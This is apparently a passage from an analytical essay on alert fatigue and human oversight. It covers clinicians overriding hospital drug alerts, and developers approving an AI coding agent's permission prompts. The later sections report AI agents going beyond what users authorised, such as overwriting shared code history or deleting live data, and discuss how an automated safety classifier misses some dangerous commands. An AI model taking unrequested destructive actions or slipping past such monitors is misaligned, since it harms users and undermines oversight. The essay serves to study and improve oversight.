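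The designer can prepare a shadow variable for the questions that the owner ignores. A sensor could measure the soil a few hours after every watering, before anyone reacts to the missing answer. The designer could use the answered questions to check whether the reading is related to the owner's verdict, but not whether the owner's silence is connected with the reading in some other way. For example, the owner might ignore questions about plants in a room that is always damp. Recording the room would deal with that case, but the designer would still have to argue that no similar connection remains.

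## Clinicians who override medication and care alerts

The owner of the plant-watering robot can ignore its questions, but doctors and nurses often have to respond to a warning on a hospital computer before the software lets them continue. Hospital logs therefore contain few unanswered alerts but many overrides, in which a clinician dismisses an alert without doing what it recommends. The clinician may have considered the advice and rejected it, or clicked without reading it.

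### How an alert fires

An electronic health record stores a patient's diagnoses, test results, allergies and prescriptions. When a clinician opens the record or orders a drug, the software checks this information against rules, such as a list of drugs that interact, and displays an alert if a rule applies. Suppose a doctor at the Alabama hospital described in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) orders codeine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to morphine. The software displays an alert because the two drugs belong to the same class. The order waits until the doctor withdraws it or overrides the alert and selects a reason.

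Alerts that halt a clinician's work are called interruptive. Passive alerts, such as an icon at the edge of the screen, let the clinician keep working. Besides drug warnings, many systems show reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test, often when the clinician opens the patient's record.

A clinician can respond to an interruptive alert in up to four ways, depending on the system. They can accept it, which usually opens or places the recommended order. They can override it and give a reason, or defer it until the patient's next visit. Some systems also let them dismiss it with one click and no explanation.

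### Where "49% to 96%" comes from

Many papers report that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, who found 17 relevant papers, nine of them with figures. van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reprinted the review, whose table shows how much the rate depends on the type of alert. These are some of its entries:

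| Type of alert | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Serious overdose | 27% |
| Less serious overdose | 53% |
| Drug interaction, Montreal primary care | 35% |
| Definite drug allergy, Boston hospital | 49% to 73% |
| Drug interaction of medium severity, Boston primary care | 96% |

The 49% is the lowest override rate one hospital recorded for allergy alerts over five years, during which its override rates rose. The 96% is for interactions of medium severity in a different setting. The table also includes rates below 49%. The review mentions serious overdoses as an exception, and suggests that the 35% is low because the Montreal researchers counted some interactions separately.

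Later papers do not always credit the range to this review. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) and *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cite it correctly. But *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* credits the same numbers to "a landmark study by Phansalkar et al." and presents them as rates for drug-interaction alerts in different healthcare systems. Readers would not learn from that description that the lower figure is for allergies or that the research is more than 20 years old.

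Recent override rates are often near the top of the range or above it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. In Alabama, Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

### Overload and desensitisation

These rates are commonly blamed on alert fatigue. Van der Sijs describes it as a mental state that arises when alerts take up too much time and mental energy, and it can lead clinicians to override important alerts along with trivial ones. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen.

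One explanation for why clinicians override alerts is overload. A clinician with many alerts and little time can't sort the useful ones from the rest, especially if most are uninformative. The other explanation is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it. If overload is the cause, a hospital should remove uninformative alerts. If desensitisation is the cause, the hospital might do better to change how old alerts look, or retire them once they have lost their effect.

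Earlier studies gave some evidence for both overload and desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public-health messages in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%, which fits overload. They also cite a study of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which fits desensitisation.

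*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, one of whom compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some said they had become complacent after seeing the same alerts repeatedly, and others said alerts took too much effort to interpret.

### What Ancker and colleagues measured

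Ancker and colleagues tested the two explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Overall, the clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings. The clearest results concern reminders, because the acceptance rate for drug warnings could hardly fall further.

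The researchers compared clinicians with different workloads, patients and alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%), so two more per visit would roughly halve it. The rate was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

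To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. They concluded that their data supported overload and not desensitisation.

The evidence against desensitisation is weak, however. It covers only six reminders, and the typical clinician was already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. A clinician who had already stopped reading reminders might ignore a new one from its first day, so the graph would show no decline.

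The evidence for overload may also reflect clinicians rejecting repeated reminders about matters they have already settled. Clinicians who had overridden a first reminder overrode 88% of its repeats. If clinicians accepted first-time reminders at a constant rate and never accepted a repeat, raising the share of repeats from the median of 26% to 31% would lower the overall acceptance rate by about 7% (69/74 ≈ 0.93). The estimated drop was 10%, with a confidence interval of 5% to 14%, so repeats could account for it even if they did not affect how carefully clinicians read everything else.

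One result does not fit a general overload. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, with a rate 91% higher for each additional warning. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs, might explain this. Unmeasured differences between clinicians could also have contributed to the other results, because the number of alerts was not randomized.

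The study measured how often clinicians accepted alerts, but later papers have sometimes described it as a study of attention. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, for example, cites it as showing that clinicians pay less attention to each alert when they receive more. Reduced attention could explain why clinicians accepted fewer alerts, but they may also have read the alerts and disagreed.

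### When an override is the right decision

A doctor may have good reasons to prescribe two drugs that interact. The patient may have taken them together for years, there may be no good alternative, or the doctor may plan to monitor the risk with blood tests. The alert may also rely on an outdated list of medicines. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid alert.

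*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Experts then judged eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and considered 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. Because the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, the 68.2% may not apply to their colleagues.

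Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of drug interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides appear appropriate, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*.

Alerts may also fire for the wrong person or at the wrong time. For *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Mayo Clinic reviewed about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven produced nearly half of all overrides over six months. The most frequent warned doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medicines. It fired if a doctor started the task before a pharmacist had finished their part, and users took no action 99% of the time. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the patient's problem list included depression,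 even if depression was not why the patient was in hospital.

A third alert warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, when the Mayo Clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Its designers meant it for infection-control staff, but it interrupted bedside nurses, who felt the matter was outside their job. The nurses could have overridden it for these reasons without being tired of alerts.

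### The kidney-disease alert

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, used in a randomised trial in 15 primary-care clinics. When a doctor opened an eligible patient's record, the alert recommended starting a blood-pressure drug or raising the dose, and offered a blood test and a specialist's advice. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, defer it or give a reason for overriding it.

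The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%).

| Stated response | Firings | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.8% |
| Will review the chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Other reason | 81 | 6.5% |
| Will order a different dose | 11 | 0.9% |
| Remind me next visit | 182 | 14.6% |

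The first three reasons account for 88% of the overrides, and all three are closer to a delay than a refusal. After one high reading, it is sensible to measure blood pressure again before prescribing a drug. Some written comments were also good reasons to reject the advice, such as an earlier allergic swelling caused by the recommended type of drug. Others were about timing. One doctor had not yet met the patient, and another asked the designers to remove an alert that "stops me from starting a visit".

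Accepting an alert, like overriding it, was not final. Accepting placed the recommended orders in an electronic basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed only about a third of the blood test orders placed there, and none of the requests for a specialist's advice. In four cases, doctors appear to have prescribed a drug by mistake. One of these was discovered when a patient found an unfamiliar medicine on their visit summary.

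Yet the alert changed what doctors did. In the trial, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not see it. Blood pressure also fell more among the patients whose doctors saw the alert. Some doctors probably overrode the alert, rechecked the patient's blood pressure and then prescribed the drug in the usual way. The log would count these cases as overrides.

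The stated reasons are weak evidence of what any particular doctor was thinking. A doctor who only wanted to clear the screen could choose "will review chart" as easily as one who meant it, and one comment was only the letter "x". Deferring required no explanation, so Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have deferred to avoid the question. In 18 of the 182 deferrals, the doctor deferred again at a later visit.

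### Why an override rate cannot measure fatigue

Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 should change the prescription. The first reads every alert and always decides correctly. The second reads none and accepts one in ten at random.

| | Reads every alert | Reads none |
|---|---|---|
| Important alerts accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Unimportant alerts accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
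| Overrides that experts would call appropriate | 100% | 90% |
| Important alerts missed | 0 | 90 |

A doctor who considers each alert and one who dismisses them unread can have the same override rate. Expert review of the overrides only slightly helps to distinguish the two, because most of the alerts were unimportant and the doctor who dismisses them unread will usually be right. The finding that 84% of overrides in intensive care were appropriate might therefore reflect good judgment, or only the fact that about 84% of the alerts did not matter. Approval rates for the actions of AI agents have the same problem.

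A better test is whether clinicians override important alerts less often than unimportant ones, because a response is informative only if it depends on whether the alert was right. The studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed provide some evidence that clinicians do. At a New York hospital, doctors overrode 68% of all warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems, but 48% of those that reviewers judged correct. In the earlier table, doctors overrode serious overdose alerts about half as often as less serious ones.

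In Alabama, clinicians overrode almost the same share of allergy alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) as they did otherwise (98.9%). Their override rates were also nearly the same for drugs that the patient had received before (98.9%) and drugs with no record of earlier use (98.8%). If past use persuaded clinicians to override, these last two rates should differ more.

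Masud and colleagues acknowledge that many of the overrides may have been automatic. Doctors at the hospital told them informally that they often anticipate these alerts and select a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common reason in the log, at 43%, was that the clinician had noted the interaction and would take precautions. The log does not show whether clinicians who selected this reason had read the alert.

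But the allergy records were also poor. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug recorded as an allergy, and many of the recorded reactions were side effects such as nausea. A careful doctor might have overridden nearly all of these alerts too.

A clinician's response time does not show whether they were fatigued or whether they thought about the alert. Many of the doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues said they could recognise familiar alerts by title or colour and dismiss them at once, and often did not feel fatigued by this. Some alerts were useful even though they were quickly overridden, because they had prompted the doctor to think. Newton and colleagues recommend combining logs with clinicians' own reports.

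In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), 55% of responding doctors at a Japanese university hospital said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. Only 154 of the 615 doctors and dentists invited responded. The figure could be too high if those most annoyed by alerts were more likely to respond, or too low if those who ignore alerts also tend to ignore surveys.

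### Retiring alerts

Removing uninformative alerts is the most direct way to reduce overload, but a lower override rate afterwards does not show that clinicians are paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them.

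After their survey, Takizawa and colleagues' hospital removed two alerts that it considered unimportant for safety. One flagged prescriptions containing a "powerful drug". The other flagged prescriptions containing seven or more drugs, which lower the hospital's reimbursement. Together they had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. The researchers compared prescribing in the 12 months before and after the change. The share of prescriptions with powerful drugs did not change immediately and then declined. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, apparently because the second alert had been influencing some doctors. The researchers observed no harm to patients from the change, but the study had no comparison hospital, and prescribing rates do not show whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

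The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024). The units switched in random order to a system that displayed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Among the 9,887 patients in the trial, the number of high-risk combinations received fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) after adjustment for differences between units and patients.

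This outcome is much more useful than an override rate because it measures what patients were given. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The trial introduced them in the other four, so the 12% combines the effects of adding alerts and reducing them. The result supports displaying a short list of important alerts, but does not show how much of the benefit came from removing the unimportant ones.

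A hospital also has to decide which alerts are unimportant. Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists at a Dutch university hospital whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 frequently overridden alerts for everyone, and found only limited opportunities to do so. An alert that a kidney specialist finds useless may still help a surgeon.

### Severity tiers and hard stops

Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers, interrupting clinicians for serious risks and showing passive messages for minor ones. The Dutch trial resembles a system with only the top tier. Labelling alerts by seriousness may help less than sorting them into tiers. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the alert text, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts. That could be an improvement if the additional overrides were of minor alerts, but the total number of overrides again does not show whether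 they were.

At the highest tier, the software can make an alert nearly impossible to override. Penn Medicine tested one of these "near-hard-stop" alerts in a randomised trial. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the near-hard-stop alerts, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group.

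A review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None of them was harmed. The trial had counted every abandoned order as the desired response, although some patients needed both drugs. A hard stop withholds treatment unless the clinician gets past it, and withholding treatment is not always the safer choice.

### Requiring a written reason

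A request for a reason is more likely to change behaviour if someone else will read the answer. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot trial, describes an alert that appeared when clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections that don't usually need them. The alert prompted them to write a justification, which other clinicians would see in the patient's record. If they wrote nothing, the prescription could still go ahead, but the record would state that they had given no justification. Cancelling the antibiotic avoided both entries.

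In a larger randomised trial, this approach reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control group, according to a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Comparing clinicians with their peers reduced it by 5.2 points more, while suggesting alternative treatments made no significant difference. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control group, so a study without one would have greatly overstated the benefit. Clinicians in that group may have prescribed less because they knew researchers were watching.

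Much of the effect disappeared after the alerts stopped. Medical Xpress (2017) reported the rates of inappropriate prescribing when the trial ended and a year later:

| Group | End of trial | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control | 14% | 12% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from about 8 points to 2. The clinicians had evidently not formed a lasting habit, so a hospital would probably have to keep the alert in place. Even then, clinicians might not keep writing real justifications for years, given how the doctors in Alabama chose their reasons.

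### Sending alerts to someone else

If an alert reaches the wrong person, the hospital can redirect it. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the isolation alert silently to infection-control staff instead of to bedside nurses, but they give no results for the change. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also recommends matching alerts to roles. It mentions a project that reduced interruptions for nurses by retiring or redesigning alerts, though fewer interruptions do not by themselves show that care improved.

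Professions respond to alerts differently. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings, about four times the 0.2% accepted by doctors in the same clinics, but only 19 nurse practitioners took part. Sending them more of the drug warnings might raise acceptance, but a hospital would still need to check whether they were accepting the right ones.

### Filters that learn from overrides

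A hospital could also train a model to predict which alerts a clinician will override, and hide those. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such filters have shown promise only in single-site studies. Their training data are a basic problem because clinicians dismiss some alerts unread, and a filter that treats every override as proof that the alert was useless will learn from those too.

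In the Alabama records, an extreme case, a filter that hid every allergy alert would correctly predict clinicians' responses 98.9% of the time. It would also hide every alert about a potentially life-threatening reaction, about 8,000 a year. High accuracy in predicting past overrides therefore does not show that a filter is safe.

The filter could also keep the hospital from discovering the filter's mistakes, since nobody can respond to an alert that never appears. This resembles the loop that Robinson and colleagues described in active learning, but here the system stops collecting responses to the hidden alerts altogether. Showing clinicians a random sample of these alerts would produce new responses, but if clinicians had been clicking through alerts without reading them, they would probably dismiss these as well. The hospital would do better to have pharmacists review the sample without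 seeing what the clinician had done, and to train the filter on the pharmacists' judgments.

Masud and colleagues propose a rule that relies on the patient's history instead. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. The researchers suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

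This rule is also partly circular. A doctor may have overridden the first alert without reading it, and the rule would then treat the fact that the patient received the drug as a reason to hide the next alert. The records Masud and colleagues used show that patients received the drug, but not that they tolerated it. Before suppressing an alert, a hospital could check the patient's notes for a rash, breathing trouble or emergency treatment after the earlier dose.

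## Developers asked to approve an AI agent's actions

An AI coding agent asks the developer using it for permission to take actions such as deleting a folder or installing a program. The developer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. Most are harmless, so a developer who approves them all without reading them will rarely notice any ill effect.

### How a permission prompt works

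A coding agent is a language model connected to software that can read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a failing test. The agent reads the relevant files without asking, then proposes a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops and asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

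The developer can also approve certain commands in advance by telling Claude Code not to ask about them again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for some shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything. In 25% of interactive sessions, the user had turned off nearly all prompts from the start.

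### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they receive. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and attributed approval fatigue to repeated prompts. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Like clinicians' override rates, the approval rate doesn't distinguish careful users from careless ones, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe.

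Users are much less likely to approve plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes out what it intends to do, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they are evidently willing to refuse the agent when they have an opinion about what it is asking.

But rejecting a plan often means something different from refusing a command. Instead of approving a plan, users can choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. They may want a simpler design or a different file name. Plans are also longer than commands, and users see far fewer of them. The 39% therefore does not show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan, or that they read plans carefully because they see few of them.

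### One dangerous command per tester

A planted error gives better evidence because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect on the computer. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their approvals.

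Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a language model that reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
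| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Anthropic also reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so those who saw the late prompts may have been less careful from the start.

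Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, compared with 86% overall, so shorter sessions would have helped only slightly. The testers may not have understood the command, or may have seen approving prompts as a chore to get through so they could finish the paid task.

The setting makes the second explanation plausible. A developer who could lose a week of their own work has more reason to read a prompt than a tester in someone else's practice project, and knows better which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. Even so, it would have to be very wrong to reverse the comparison, because developers who did three times as well would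 still catch only 41%.

The classifier may also perform less well in ordinary work. For the earlier post, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and the developer who made the request would know that.

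A high catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The early version needlessly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. The report on the tester study gives no false-alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. A company in that position may, even unintentionally, choose examples that resemble the dangers its classifier is already designed to detect. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

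### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

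These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag manual and auto-mode sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not publish the session counts or flagging rates needed to rule this out.

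Users had also chosen their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, making manual approval look worse than it is, or auto mode may have attracted less careful users, making auto mode look worse than it is. A trial that assigned the mode at random and counted harm across all sessions would avoid both problems.

### A reviewer who can handle only so many requests

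Asking people to approve more actions could let more dangerous ones through if people read less carefully as requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, runs the actions that score below a threshold, and escalates the rest to a person. Turan labelled 125 mostly difficult actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked.

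Turan also assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake: 50 for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe action. With a reviewer who never made a mistake, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

The simulation then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number *n* is

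r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to that point they catch everything, and beyond it their reliability falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the fiftieth request gets a reliability of 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and every request from the sixty-fifth onward gets 0.2.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
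|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has an average reliability of 0.48 when they receive all 125 requests, and 0.65 when they receive only 80 (64%). Sending fewer requests lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer's higher reliability on the others more than makes up for this.

As Turan says, this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer's reliability stayed at any constant level above zero, escalating everything would let the least danger through. The result also depends on the order of the requests, because safe requests do harm only when they tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, escalating everything would again be the safest policy in this simulation. Developers could arrange this for actions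 that can wait to be reviewed together, but an agent in the middle of a task usually needs an answer before its next step.

The percentages are a poor basis for choosing settings, because about two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous or needed approval, whereas most of a coding agent's requests are routine. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and proposes a human study to measure their reliability.

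### Learning when to defer to a person

Researchers working on "learning to defer" train systems to decide which cases to handle themselves and which to pass to a person. The basic rule is to give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right. For example, software that is 80% likely to classify a scan correctly should pass it to a radiologist who is 90% likely to be right, but not to one who is 75% likely.

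Most of these methods assume that a person's accuracy stays the same all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace this assumption in a method they call FALCON. In their simulation, a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then declines according to

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − m))),

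where *n* is the number of cases the person has handled, *m* is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. With a peak of 95%, a floor of 50%, k = 0.09 and m = 100, accuracy is 94% after 60 cases and 51% after 140.

Passing a case to the person now makes them less accurate later, so the system has to plan ahead, which FALCON learns to do through reinforcement learning. It receives a reward for each correct classification, whether the system or the person made it, and a penalty that grows if it passes too many or too few cases to the person. The system can then save the person's attention for the cases where they will help most.

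The table compares FALCON with the best of four earlier methods on a collection of everyday images. Each score is roughly the average accuracy, in percent, as the share of cases the software handles goes from none to all.

| Simulated person | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate throughout | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4 | 72.4 |

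Keeping track of workload made little difference when the person barely tired, and added about 5 points when they tired quickly. But the training and the test used the same kind of simulated fatigue. Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again did best. The answers were still simulated, and the images showed colon tissue instead of breasts. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, so a manager can't use it to decide when to schedule a break.

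Teams raise another problem, because their members have different skills and are not always at work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for teams that review possible fraud. One model estimates how likely the software is to be right about each case, and another does the same for each analyst. An optimiser then assigns all the cases at once to minimise the expected cost of errors, without giving any analyst more cases than their limit.

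Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two cases. In the first case, the software has a 40% chance of error and the analyst has a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 20% and 5%. The analyst would reduce the risk of error by 30 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second, so they should take the first. But if an error in the second case would do three times as much harm, they should take the second, since 3 × 15 is more than 30.

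DeCCaF lets the operator set each analyst's case limit when assigning work, so an absent analyst gets a limit of zero. Alves and colleagues warn against a common alternative, which trains the software to specialise in the cases it will keep and does not penalise its errors on cases meant for people. If those people are absent, the software has to take over the cases it handles worst. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods.

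Many methods for learning how good each expert is need every expert to label every training case, but in practice often only one person reviews each case. DeCCaF can learn from one label per case by training a single model for the whole team. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) addresses both missing expert labels and the distribution of work.

The reason a label is missing still matters here. If a manager gives the hardest cases to the most experienced analyst, and the records do not show which cases were hard, that analyst may appear no better than a novice. An assignment system would then send that analyst too few hard cases. Recording how the manager chose an analyst, or assigning some cases at random, would help correct this.

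### When nobody answers the prompt

A permission prompt in an interactive session waits until the developer responds. But developers also run Claude Code from scripts that nobody watches, where waiting could leave a job stuck indefinitely. According to Anthropic's documentation, in recent versions these runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it. A separate mode, dontAsk, denies every action that would otherwise lead to a prompt.

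The automated reviewer can also fail to answer. Anthropic's servers may take too long to check an action, or Claude Code may be unable to read the reply. In either case, Claude Code denies the action. But if the reviewer is unavailable to check work that one agent delegated to another, the second agent's report still goes through, with a note telling the first agent to verify the work.

An agent that is denied one action can look for a safer way to reach the same goal instead of ending the task. In an interactive session, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user has to approve actions again. In a script with nobody to ask, Claude Code blocks the action but lets the agent continue with the rest of its work. Anthropic's earlier post described stopping the whole run at that point. Continuing saves more of the work, but the developer may still return to an unfinished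 job.

### Automated review or a different role for people

Since August 2026, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for a growing range of users. The argument for this is that an automated classifier does not tire and can check each action within moments, so the agent can work for hours without interruption. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier post, Anthropic said that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

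*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires, and that developers should therefore redesign the human role. Someone who spends the day approving commands no longer practises the work and is less ready to step in when something goes wrong. Tired users' approvals may also affect training. If a developer treats these approvals as evidence that the agent did well, training will reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, which users will then examine even less.

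Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to what people review and when:

- The agent finishes a unit of work and displays all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate.
- Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers plant known errors, and give a break or retraining to reviewers who miss them.
- Reviewers take turns, have enforced breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.

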